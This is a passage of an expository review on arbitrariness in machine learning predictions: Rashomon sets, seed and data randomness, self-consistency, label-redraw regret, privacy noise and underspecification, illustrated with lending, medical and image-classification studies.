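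The lemma also applies to runs that pass a fixed performance cap, because these runs all come from one distribution. It does not apply to a set built around a baseline, because the baseline is the best model in the class and swapping it for another member may change the expected churn.

### The models a developer might have deployed

The strongest argument for defining the set by training is that the set then contains the models the developer might really have used. The lender in the earlier examples could easily have used a different seed, but it was never going to look for the one classifier that reverses a particular applicant's prediction. Ganesh and colleagues describe the good models as those likely to be deployed in practice. Watson-Daniels and colleagues similarly refer to "prospective models", which might replace the one in use.

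On this view, the strength of an applicant's complaint that a refusal was bad luck depends on how many of the lender's training runs would have approved the loan. The complaint is strong if 90% would have and much weaker if only 1% would have, even though a model that approves the loan exists in both cases.

The probabilities also help with very flexible model classes. For almost any new applicant, such a class contains a model that reverses the prediction, but if training rarely returns such a model for a clear-cut applicant, p stays close to 0 or 1. For a borderline applicant, p may be close to 0.5.

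The argument is particularly strong for private training. An ordinary lender could search for an equally accurate model that is fairer or easier to interpret. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on random noise for privacy cannot steer training toward such a model without weakening the privacy guarantee, and can get one only by chance. The other good models in the class are therefore not real options for that developer.

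Defining the set by T also includes steps that a description of the hypothesis class may leave out. Long and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict how well students would do. Forests with different seeds mostly agreed. The researchers then applied a method that makes error rates more equal between groups but slightly reduces accuracy. Predictions for about half of the students were still consistent across seeds, but for 20% they had become comparable to a coin flip. The models still had similar accuracy and fairness scores, so comparing those scores would not have revealed the inconsistency.

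A fairness requirement can increase disagreement between models, even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues give a simple example in which each model is a single cutoff on a single number. Without the requirement, one cutoff is best, but it is not fair enough to meet the requirement. Two of the cutoffs that do meet it are equally accurate but treat people near the boundary differently.

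### Dependence on the developer's habits

The main objection is that this view makes the set depend on how a particular developer trains its models. Two lenders with the same data and hypothesis class may have different sets because one trains for longer or uses larger batches. Refusing an applicant could then count as arbitrary at one lender but not at the other.

*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) builds sets for a single task in several ways. One version uses 500 different seeds, which control the initial weights and the order of the data. Another varies the batch size, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the weight-update rule. A third trains on 100 random selections of 12 of the 18 features. The last changes all of these at once and continues until 20 models meet the performance requirements. Each version could reasonably describe the models a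 developer might have had.

Ganesh and colleagues divide a developer's choices into three kinds. Some are intentional, made with an understanding of their effects, such as using a simple model so that people can interpret it. Others are conventional, such as keeping popular settings without checking whether they suit the task. The rest are arbitrary, such as the choice of seed. Most real choices mix these kinds, so it is unclear which belong to the fixed recipe T and which the developer might have made differently.

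Treating the seed as fixed would make the definition useless. A lender could set the seed to 0 in its training procedure and, apart from hardware variation, get the same model every time. Disagreement would then be zero for every applicant, but nobody would be better off. The definition therefore has to include the models that other seeds would have produced, even if the lender always uses the same one.

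The same reasoning could apply to a learning rate that the lender copied from a tutorial. But nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so it makes sense to treat all seeds as equally likely. Learning rates have no such natural distribution, so p would depend on the distribution the analyst chose.

Selection raises a similar problem. Many developers train several models and deploy the one with the best validation score, so the deployed model is not a typical draw from T(D). Including the selection in T solves this, so that one run means training, say, 20 models and keeping the best. T then describes what the developer does more accurately, but a single draw takes 20 times as much computation.

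Training runs may also agree because many developers make the same conventional choices, which tends to make their models behave alike. Ganesh and colleagues call this homogenization. An applicant refused by every lender might have been accepted by a model trained with a procedure that none of them used.

Runs can also agree because they learn the same shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped predict the labels, so retrained copies would probably rely on them too. The runs could then almost never disagree, even though the classifier would be unreliable on patients without ink marks.

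A defender of the view can reply that it is appropriate for the set to depend on the training procedure T when the complaint is about one lender, because that lender is responsible for its procedure and can state exactly which steps it leaves to chance. The standard set also depends on human choices, since somebody has to pick the hypothesis class. This reply is convincing for complaints about luck, but it does not help a regulator who wants to know whether a fairer model exists. Answering that question still requires searching the whole class.

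### Training across several parties

Heilmann and colleagues extend the Rashomon set to federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of these parties, called clients. They train it further on their own records and send back the results, which the server averages into a new model. The final model can depend on which clients take part in each round, so this is another possible source of variation between runs.

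It also becomes less clear what counts as similar performance, because two models may be equally accurate overall but not at every hospital. Heilmann and colleagues therefore define three kinds of set:

- Global: the server averages the difference in performance over all the clients that evaluate the models, and the average must be within the tolerance.
- t-agreement: the difference must be within the tolerance for at least a share t of those clients.
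- Individual: each client has its own set, based on its own data.

In their example, the tolerance is 0.002 and three clients hold 1,000, 500 and 500 records. Two models differ in accuracy by 0.001 at the first client, 0.001 at the second and 0.003 at the third. The weighted average difference is 0.0015, so the models belong to the same global set. They also belong to the same t-agreement set if t is at most two-thirds, but not to the same individual set at the third client.

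The definitions follow Ganesh and colleagues in comparing models in pairs, which can make it unclear which models belong in the same set. If three models are 80.0%, 80.8% and 81.6% accurate and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the middle one is within tolerance of each of the others, but those two differ by 1.6 points. In their experiments, Heilmann and colleagues avoid this by comparing every model with a baseline.

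The experiments used 400 candidate models for each configuration, trained on two census datasets and a set of handwritten digits. On the Dutch census data, the global definition gave larger sets and more conflict than t-agreement did. Individual clients often had values outside the range of the global and t-agreement results, so a client such as a hospital could not rely on the overall figures to describe its own patients.

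The server can compute overall ambiguity exactly, as an average of the clients' figures weighted by their number of records. The proposed formula for discrepancy is less reliable because it multiplies each client's discrepancy by that client's share of the records and takes the largest result. If the same replacement model would change 20% of the predictions at each of two equally large clients, the true figure is 20%, but the formula gives 10%. This may partly explain why discrepancy was higher when the researchers evaluated the models on one central dataset.

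The 400 candidates differed in their random initial weights, the number of training rounds and the number of clients in each round. A developer chooses the last two, so the resulting sets cover a family of related procedures. A federation that always trained with the same settings could have a smaller set.

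## The view that chance in the data must be counted too

A logistic regression usually has a single best solution for a given dataset, so a lender that trains one without adding noise gets the same model every time. Counting only the randomness in training therefore gives zero disagreement for every applicant. But the lender could easily have had different records, so some researchers also treat the dataset as a random draw and ask which models the lender might have had with different data.

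### The dataset as one draw

A lender's records cover the people who happened to borrow from it in certain years. Their labels also depend partly on chance, since one borrower may lose a job and default while another in the same position keeps the job and repays. The lender wants to predict what future applicants will do, and a different sample from the same population would have served just as well. It therefore has no more reason to prefer one sample than to prefer one random seed.

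*Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) makes a similar argument. Developers adopt a model because they expect the process behind it to work well on unseen cases. That process is the same whichever dataset it starts from. If it justifies the lender's model, it equally justifies the model that another draw of the data would have produced.

Counting chance in the data changes p from the share of positive predictions over runs on one dataset to the share over runs on all the datasets the lender might have collected.

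### Self-consistency

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures this kind of variation for each person separately. It defines self-consistency as the probability that two models trained by the same procedure on different datasets of the same size make the same prediction for a person.

Researchers normally have only one dataset, so Cooper and colleagues imitate fresh ones with the bootstrap:

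1. Set aside 20–30% of the records as a test set.
2. Draw 101 bootstrap samples from the remaining records.
3. Train one model on each sample.
4. For each person in the test set, count how many models predict each label, and work out how often a pair of models agrees.

They repeat all of this for several different splits into training and test records, usually ten.

Suppose that B₀ of the B models predict default for an applicant and B₁ predict repayment. There are B(B − 1) ordered pairs of different models, and 2B₀B₁ of them conflict. The estimate is therefore:

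self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If 81 of 101 models predict repayment and 20 predict default, self-consistency is about 0.68. It ranges from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree.

As the number of models grows, self-consistency approaches 1 − 2p(1 − p). This equals 1 − μ/2, where μ is the disagreement measure from the previous section, now computed over random datasets. At a self-consistency of 0.75, μ is 0.5 and about 85% of the models give the same label.

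Self-consistency does not depend on whether a prediction is correct, so all 101 models could make the same prediction for a person and be wrong. Cooper and colleagues also set no accuracy requirement, so their 101 models are a sample from a distribution, not a Rashomon set.

### Benchmark results

Cooper and colleagues first published their results in January 2023. They used standard fairness datasets and a larger set of US mortgage applications. For random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so their predictions were practically random, depending on which training sample was used.

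The table gives the percentage of people in four of the datasets whose self-consistency is below 0.75. Old Adult is a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000. Taiwan Credit is for predicting default on credit card payments.

| Dataset | Groups | Logistic regression | Decision trees | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,167 records) | white / non-white | 22.1 / 23.2 | 64.2 / 62.3 | 53.6 / 53.9 |
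| Old Adult (30,162) | women / men | 1.8 / 4.4 | 18.2 / 37.7 | 11.2 / 28.4 |
| Taiwan Credit (30,000) | women / men | 2.1 / 2.5 | 56.7 / 59.9 | 24.0 / 28.1 |
| Texas mortgages, 2017 (576,978) | women / men | 1.0 / 1.0 | 36.2 / 34.2 | 28.4 / 26.7 |

The logistic regression figures are the clearest evidence for counting chance in the data. Cooper and colleagues fixed the settings and used a solver that makes no random choices, so a second run on the same sample would have given the same model, with no disagreement over seeds for anyone. Yet more than a fifth of the people in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency below 0.75. Random forests make random choices during training, so their figures may partly reflect those choices.

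The results also depend heavily on the model class. In a dataset of more than half a million mortgage records, 1% of applicants fell below 0.75 under logistic regression, but about a third did under decision trees, so a large dataset does not guarantee stable predictions from a flexible model.

On Old Adult, men were more than twice as likely as women to fall below 0.75. This may be because fewer women were borderline, since the random forests predicted a high income for only about 10% of women, compared with 30% of men. Cooper and colleagues rarely found such large differences between groups elsewhere.

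The researchers also drew a less secure conclusion, that most of these benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a method for improving fairness, and that earlier studies had mistaken chance for unfairness. Individual models had very different error rates for different groups, but the gaps mostly shrank to a few percentage points once they averaged over many models or withheld the least consistent predictions.

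However, the false positive and false negative rates in their results add up to the total error rate, so both are shares of everyone in a group. A false positive rate is normally a share of the people who did not reoffend, and a false negative rate is normally a share of those who did.

For logistic regression on COMPAS, the published false positive rates are 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people, a gap of about 2 percentage points. Under the usual definition, the same results give false positive rates of about 29% and 21%, a gap of 8 points, and false negative rates of about 37% and 53%. All these rates are averages over many models, so chance in the training sample does not explain the gaps. The conversion doesn't affect the self-consistency figures, because they don't use the error rates.

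### Observational multiplicity

George and colleagues concentrate on chance in the labels. A lender may want a model that estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, but it has records only of whether each past borrower repaid. Each of these labels is one draw from a probability that nobody observes. If 100 similar borrowers each had an 80% chance of repaying, the lender might record 76 repayments or 85.

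George and colleagues assume only that the recorded features do not fully determine repayment, and that adding a reasonable number of further features would not change this. Repayment need not be random in any deeper sense.

They use the term observational multiplicity for the differences between models that result from chance in data collection. Even if training is deterministic, collecting data and then training on it is a random process that defines a distribution over models. The deployed model is one sample from that distribution.

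They illustrate this with three linear classifiers, each trained on the same points with newly drawn labels. Between draws, four of the points switch sides of the decision boundary and the training loss varies substantially.

This view is hard to combine with the standard definition because a model's loss changes with the draw of the labels. A model trained on one draw may have a high loss on another, so a Rashomon set built from the second could exclude it. George and colleagues accept this because they group models by a shared selection process, regardless of how the models score on a particular dataset.

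### Regret

To measure how much the labels matter for one person, George and colleagues define regret as the variance of the person's predicted probability when the labels are redrawn:

regret(x) = Var[ f′(x) ], where f′ is the model that T returns on D′

Here D′ has the same people and features as D, but each label is a new draw from that person's true probability. The name comes from online learning, where regret measures the loss from having to act before knowing the outcome of a random event. In this case the random event has already happened, but the lender saw it only once.

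George and colleagues prove an approximate formula for logistic regression. In a simple case with two unrelated groups, where the n people in each group have identical features and the same probability p of a positive label, it reduces to:

regret ≈ p(1 − p) / n

With p = 0.5 and 25 people, regret is 0.01, so the predicted probability has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 2,500 people, the standard deviation is 1 point. Regret is therefore highest for people whose outcomes are hard to predict and who have few others like them in the data.

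Regret measures how much the estimated probability varies, so it can rank applicants differently from self-consistency. With a cutoff of 0.5, an applicant whose estimate averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10 would nearly always get the same label. An applicant whose estimate averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01 would get each label about half the time, despite having a hundredth of the regret.

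### Estimating regret from the model itself

A lender cannot give its past borrowers the same loans again to see what happens. George and colleagues therefore simulate new labels:

1. Train a model on the original data and record its predicted probability for each person.
2. Draw a new label for each person at random, using that predicted probability.
3. Train a new model on the same features and the new labels, and record its predictions.
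4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then compute the variance of each person's predictions.

The method is circular. Redrawing the labels correctly requires the true probabilities, which the model is meant to estimate. If its estimates are wrong, the simulated labels will be wrong too.

Overconfident models are a particular problem. If a classifier gives everyone a probability of exactly 0 or 1, step 2 produces the same labels every time, and the estimated regret is zero for everyone, however sensitive the classifier is to its data.

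George and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is generally biased. They argue that it is still meaningful, because a developer who deploys a model expresses some confidence in its probabilities, and the simulated labels are plausible if those probabilities are right. A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one. It means that the model's own probabilities imply unstable predictions, while a low estimate may only reflect overconfidence.

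They tested the method on datasets about breast cancer, bank marketing and sleep apnoea. They kept the real features but generated the labels from a known logistic model so they could compute the true regret. For each dataset they ran 100 trials with different starting labels, and each estimate used 300 redraws.

The estimates generally rose with the true regret and clustered around it. But for some people the estimate varied widely from one set of starting labels to another, and a lender would have only one set. On the bank data, the method typically underestimated regret for the people whose true regret was highest. Many of them were in very small categories, some with only 14 or 16 members in a dataset of about 41,000.

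The logistic regression tests also favoured the method, because a logistic model had generated the labels. Random forests, which lacked this advantage, gave estimates that were steadier but less tightly centred on the true values.

George and colleagues also applied the method to about 13 million US home loans from the mortgage company Fannie Mae, dating from 2020 to mid-2024. They used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, to predict whether a borrower would fall 30 days behind on payments.

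For 98% of the loans, the estimated regret was below 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point. The highest value was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. Borrowers who had fallen behind were more likely to have high regret. An average over all borrowers would hide the instability for this small group. These estimates have the same circularity, and no true values exist to check them against.

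### Rashomon sets across resampled datasets

Chance in the data can also be added to the standard definition without considering how training finds a model. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) does this by computing a complete Rashomon set for each bootstrap sample.

They drew 500 bootstrap samples from 124 observations of Monk 3, a standard artificial problem. The smallest Rashomon set contained ten models and the largest more than ten thousand. The hypothesis class and the tolerance were the same throughout, so only the resampling could have caused the difference. The dataset is small, and larger ones may give steadier sets.

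The conclusions an analyst would draw from the sets also varied. Donnelly and colleagues measured how important each variable was to each model, for example by how much the model's loss increased when they shuffled its values. For one variable, importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models for one bootstrap sample, which suggests that a model can be good without using it. For another sample, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that a good model must use it.

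Their solution, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, averages over the samples:

RID(k) = average over bootstrap samples of the share of good models in which the variable's importance is at most k

Each bootstrap sample has equal weight, however many models its set contains. Suppose 8 of the 10 good models in one sample's set rely on income, and 2,000 of the 10,000 in another's do. The shares are 80% and 20%, so the average is 50%. Pooling all the models would give about 20%, because nearly all of them come from the larger set.

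The method gives every model in a set the same weight, so it ignores how often training would return each one. It also requires a complete Rashomon set for each sample, which restricts it to model classes such as small decision trees and linear models.

Donnelly and colleagues used the method to look for genes associated with high HIV activity in infected cells. They computed Rashomon sets for 738 bootstrap samples of data on 14,614 cells. The gene LINC00486, which had no known link to HIV, had an importance above zero with a probability of 78.4%. In 96.2% of the samples, the range of its importance across the good models included zero, so an analyst who saw only the range for one dataset usually could not have told whether the gene mattered.

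### Whether the bootstrap is realistic

One objection to this work is that the bootstrap creates datasets that nobody would have collected. Each sample repeats some borrowers and leaves out many others. An applicant might reasonably ask why a model trained on such a dataset should matter for a real decision.

The bootstrap can work with unrealistic samples as long as the models vary about as much as they would across real datasets. Researchers can test this when they know the process that generates the data. Donnelly and colleagues built intervals for the importance of each variable from bootstrap samples of one training set, then generated 500 fresh datasets from the same process. The intervals contained the variable's importance to the true process, measured on the fresh data, about 95% of the time. Intervals that accounted for only the bootstrap, or only the Rashomon set, failed almost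 completely for at least one variable.

This is good evidence that the bootstrap can replace fresh data, but it comes from artificial problems and concerns variable importance, so it does not show that self-consistency is accurate for individual people. Bootstrap samples contain fewer distinct records than a fresh dataset of the same size, so the models may vary too much and make self-consistency look too low. Cooper and colleagues note that the bootstrap can overestimate error. With a dataset as large as the Texas mortgage records, researchers could avoid duplicates by training on separate parts of the data, although this would measure how much models vary when trained on smaller datasets.

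Redrawing only the labels avoids duplicate borrowers, and every simulated dataset could have occurred if the model's probabilities are right. But it does not account for chance in which people borrowed.

A more basic objection would remain even if the lender could collect fresh data. The lender's records are evidence about whether an applicant will repay, and a random seed is not. Different evidence can reasonably lead to a different decision, so a lender that follows the evidence it has is not acting arbitrarily in the way it would be if it drew lots. George and colleagues themselves describe the randomness in the data as outside the practitioner's control.

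The lender may still be able to reduce it by collecting more data. In one experiment, George and colleagues started with half of the training labels and added more, beginning with the people who had the highest regret. On the breast cancer data, three extra labels were enough to match the accuracy of a model trained on all the labels. Choosing by regret also beat choosing at random on the bank data, but not consistently on the sleep apnoea data.

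Resampling cannot fill a gap in the original dataset. A lender learns about repayment only from people whose loans it approved, so every bootstrap sample leaves out the applicants it rejected. All 101 models might agree about a new applicant who resembles the rejected ones, but a self-consistency of 1 would then be only weak evidence that better data would have left the prediction unchanged.

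## How randomness in training turns into conflicting predictions

Random steps in training matter to an applicant only if they change the finished model, and in some procedures they don't. In regularised logistic regression, for example, runs with different seeds all end at practically the same model if they continue for long enough.

### When the seed makes no difference

Logistic regression multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results to get a score θ·x, where θ is the list of weights and x is the list of facts. The model predicts repayment if the score is positive. Regularisation adds a term to the loss that penalises large weights.

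The penalised loss is shaped like a bowl. The loss halfway between any two different settings of the weights is lower than the average of their losses. Two settings therefore cannot tie for the lowest loss, because the point halfway between them would have a lower loss than both. There is only one best setting, and training that keeps moving downhill approaches it from any starting point.

Summers and Dinneen tested a linear model on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Changing one starting weight by the smallest possible amount did not alter any test predictions. They made the same change to a network with one hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output. Pairs of these runs gave different predictions for 23.4% of the test images.

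Larger changes did affect the linear model. Pairs of runs conflicted on 0.5% of images when all the initial weights were new, and on 5.5% when every random step varied. This may be because real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so a run can finish near the best setting without reaching it.

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that models trained on the same dataset can make conflicting predictions if training is random and the model class is not convex. A class is convex if averaging the outputs of any two of its models gives another model in the class. Noise added for privacy can cause conflicting predictions even when the class is convex, because it moves the weights away from the best setting.

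### Adding noise for privacy

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. For every set A of possible models, the training procedure T must satisfy:

Pr[T(D) in A] ≤ e^(privacy ε) × Pr[T(D′) in A] + δ

A smaller privacy ε gives more protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Apart from those exceptions, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 1.65 times as likely when the privacy ε is 0.5, and at most about 12 times as likely when it is 2.5.

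Ordinary logistic regression fails this test. If one record shifts the best weights even slightly, training always returns a particular model with the record and never returns it without the record. A developer therefore has to randomise the outcome. Output perturbation does this by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the finished weights.

Kulynych and colleagues give a value of σ that is large enough:

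σ = C × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / privacy ε

C is the furthest one record can move the fitted weights. If C is 0.2, δ is 0.00001 and privacy ε is 0.5, the noise level σ is about 1.9. Halving privacy ε doubles σ.

The effect on one applicant follows from the way the score adds up. Noise in the first weight changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ times the size of the first fact, and so on for the other weights. The variances of independent amounts add, so the total variance is σ²(x₁² + x₂² + …), or σ²‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of the list x. The noisy score therefore follows a Gaussian centred on θ·x with standard deviation ‖x‖σ. The probability that it is positive is:

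p = Φ(θ·x / (‖x‖σ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Disagreement is then 4p(1 − p), as before. For an applicant with θ·x/‖x‖ = 0.5, the results are:

| Noise σ | θ·x / (‖x‖σ) | p | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | over 0.999 | near 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Even a confident prediction can be unstable. Suppose an applicant has a score of 5 and a ‖x‖ of 10. Logistic regression converts that score to a 99% chance of repayment, but the ratio θ·x/‖x‖ is again 0.5, so with σ = 2 about 40% of private models would predict default. The original model's confidence depends only on the score, but the effect of the noise also depends on how large the applicant's recorded values are.

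### Experiments with private training

Other methods of private training are harder to analyse, so Kulynych and colleagues measured their effects by retraining. For tables of records, they used logistic regression with objective perturbation, which adds noise to the loss before training instead of to the finished weights. They trained 5,000 models at each privacy level on each of four datasets of 358 to 1,473 records.

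One of these datasets came from a 1987 survey in Indonesia, and the task was to predict whether a couple used a long-term method of contraception. In the table, AUC is the percentage of the time a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than chance. The last column gives the lowest disagreement for any case in the test set.

| Privacy ε | Average AUC | Average μ | Lowest μ |
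|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 62.5 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 65.6 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

With the strongest privacy, no prediction in the test set was stable. Disagreement was higher for people aged 16 to 30 than for those between 30 and 40, but the gap narrowed as privacy increased and everyone's predictions approached random guesses.

Average disagreement between models can be low even when predictions for some individuals are unstable. It was fairly low on the mammography data, although the models split 58 to 42 on one patient's tumour. A clinic would deploy only one of these models, so the patient would get the same answer every time the clinic ran it, and no one could tell from that answer how close the split was.

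For CIFAR-10, the researchers could train only 50 networks per privacy level. They used DP-SGD, which limits how far any one record can shift the weights at each training step and then adds noise to the shift. Average disagreement was 0.11 at a privacy ε of about 2.2. The figure is low because it averages ten yes-or-no answers for each image, most of which are obvious. If a network answers yes only for the class it predicts, an average of 0.11 means that two networks put an image in different classes more than a quarter of the time.

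### Direct and indirect effects of noise

In the contraception data, accuracy fell as disagreement rose, so the noise could have caused disagreement in two ways. It could have directly changed predictions from run to run, regardless of its effect on accuracy. It could also have acted indirectly by making the models less accurate, since models that make more errors can disagree on more cases. If the whole effect were indirect, a private training method with better accuracy would also produce less disagreement.

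Kulynych and colleagues separated the effect of privacy level from that of accuracy using artificial data, which let them generate 20,000 test points and measure accuracy precisely. At each privacy level, they kept only the models above a certain accuracy and looked at the highest 5% of disagreement values. Disagreement differed between privacy levels even when the accuracy requirement was the same. For some points, it rose from 0 to 0.8 while accuracy fell by only 1 percentage point.

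A small tilt in the line between two classes can change many individual predictions while barely changing accuracy. Points near one end of the line may now fall on the correct side, while points near the other end fall on the wrong side.

The experiment is good evidence that noise can cause disagreement directly, independently of its effect on accuracy. But it did not hold accuracy exactly constant, because it set only a minimum, which some models could far exceed. It also used a single dataset with two features, so it does not show how much of the disagreement in the medical data was direct. The direct effect is clearer for output perturbation, where the formula for p depends on the score, the length of x and the noise, but not on accuracy.

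### Separate solutions in neural networks

Two training runs of a neural network can produce conflicting predictions even without added noise, because the loss has many low points. Some of these low points give the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, reorders the network's weights without changing its predictions. Two runs that end with different weights may therefore still make the same predictions for everyone.

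Researchers often compare two trained networks by computing the loss along the straight line between their weights. If the loss rises in between, there is a barrier, and the networks lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used barriers to study how a small change affects training:

1. Train a network up to a chosen point.
2. Copy it and change the copy's weights slightly.
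3. Finish training both networks with exactly the same data order and other random choices.
4. Measure the barrier between them.

For a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make two otherwise identical copies end up in separate basins of the loss. Reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's did not remove the loss barrier between them. A better reordering might exist, but the networks also represented the same images differently in their later layers, so they had probably learned different functions.

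### How small differences grow

Each training step depends on the current weights, so a tiny difference in weights between two runs changes the next step, which can make the difference larger. With a bowl-shaped loss, both runs still move towards the same point, but in a neural network they may end up in different basins.

Summers and Dinneen compared two training runs of a 14-layer network whose starting weights differed by one bit. Their accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, but by the end of training they were 90.0% and 90.12%. Across 100 runs with changes of this size, pairs of models still gave different labels to 10.6% of test images on average, compared with 10.7% when all the sources of randomness varied.

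A tiny change accounted for less of the variation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where pairs conflicted on 0.30% of images after a one-digit change and on 0.56% when everything varied. Wider networks disagreed less. With all sources of randomness active, conflict fell from 40.8% of images for a network an eighth of the standard width to 3.8% for one eight times the standard width. The wider networks may simply have been more accurate, which would leave less room for conflict.

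Two teams reached different conclusions about when training is most sensitive to small changes. Kwok and colleagues found that the effect of a small change dropped sharply within the first 0.5% of training. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let them vary, and found that final accuracy still varied almost as much as when runs differed from the start.

The experiments measured different things. Kwok and colleagues made one change and allowed no further randomness, while Summers and Dinneen let the runs differ at every later step. Networks with no barrier between them can also disagree on individual cases. Training may therefore settle on a basin before it determines many of the predictions.

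Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, propose that such small changes matter at the start because the starting points leading to different solutions are mixed together at every scale, so that any starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different solution. In a network with only four weights, they found the conditions known to produce this pattern. Making two starting points about 6,000 times closer only halved the chance that they would lead to different outcomes.

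Their evidence for larger networks is less direct. They trained about 500,000 networks in total, and in their main example the chance of a different outcome hardly changed as the gap between starting points shrank by ten orders of magnitude. That example used digits with half of the labels randomised, but they report similar results without the randomised labels. They defined an outcome by which hidden units had stopped contributing, so networks with different outcomes could still make the same predictions. However, a separate measure of what the networks had learned improved very little when the starting points were closer. If this pattern holds generally, a developer who wants runs to agree would need to match their starting weights exactly, because bringing them closer would not be enough.

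Training is usually more stable when it starts from a network that has already learned another task. Kwok and colleagues found that these pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. With language models, however, longer pre-training sometimes made later training less stable.

### What the training data leave open

Growing differences explain how two runs diverge, but not why both can still perform well. D'Amour and colleagues attribute underspecification to the data, which often contain too little information to determine how a model should behave, especially on unusual inputs.

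Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model in which two values are unknown, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. (D does not stand for the dataset here.) Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.7 and D is 2, and also if β is 0.3 and D is 10. In the first case the epidemic peaks with about 5% of the population infected at once, and in the second about 30%. Both fit the early data equally well, so the forecast depends on the value of D from which training happens to start.

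D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which some weights are random and stay fixed during training. Two random draws of these weights gave models with the same test error. The researchers could then find a small shift in the inputs that tripled one model's error and hardly affected the other's. An ordinary test set would not distinguish these models because it comes from the same source as the training data.

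The researchers found a similar problem in networks that developers use in practice. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed. All the copies were about 76% accurate. The researchers then tested the copies on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. Pairs of copies gave conflicting predictions 24.5% of the time on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, and 50.9% of the time on ObjectNet.

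Some of this increase is due to lower accuracy. The copies were right on only about 26% of ObjectNet images, and models that are usually wrong have many ways to conflict. A larger classifier, pre-trained on 300 million images, was 52% accurate on ObjectNet, and its copies conflicted on 25.3% of the images, still well above the 9.4% for the matching ImageNet photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues also found differences that accuracy cannot explain in language models trained to rate how similar two sentences are. They pre-trained five copies of BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times. All 100 versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had each version compare a sentence about someone in a given profession, such as a doctor, with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. The correlation between the gap in these two similarity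 ratings and the share of women in the profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

Later studies report similar variation in other language models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds and tested them for cognitive biases. Bias scores were near zero for some seeds and much higher for others, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied somewhat less. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order was the same. Because their accuracy differed so much, some of these models might not qualify for the same Rashomon set.

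### Different rules from the same examples

A model's internal rule is usually hard to identify. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, designed a task in which the possible rules are simple enough to recognise. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The training examples fitted two rules:

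- Counting: accept the string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.
- Nesting: accept the string only if every closing parenthesis also matches an earlier opening one.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get a perfect score with either one. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, where the rules conflict. Some models used a third rule on these strings and accepted anything that began with an opening parenthesis.

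| String | In training? | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| `()))` | yes | reject | reject | accept |
| `())(` | no | accept | reject | accept |
| `)()(` | no | accept | reject | reject |

All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On unfamiliar ones, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly, 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time, and 18 followed the first-symbol rule. The rest met none of these criteria, though some came close to following one of the rules.

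The first-symbol rule would fail on many training strings, so the 18 models that used it must have handled familiar strings some other way. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from an early stage of training. Many other models seemed to pass through a similar stage before settling on counting.

The 270 models differed in their number of layers (one, two or three) as well as their seed. The researchers also varied the number of attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the string, and the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small. Some of these choices had large effects. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, and the first-symbol rule appeared only in one-layer models trained without weight decay.

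To isolate the effect of chance, Li and colleagues compared models that shared all these settings. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, could shift accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points. The shift was much smaller for many settings, so the developer's choices affected how much accuracy depended on the random seed.

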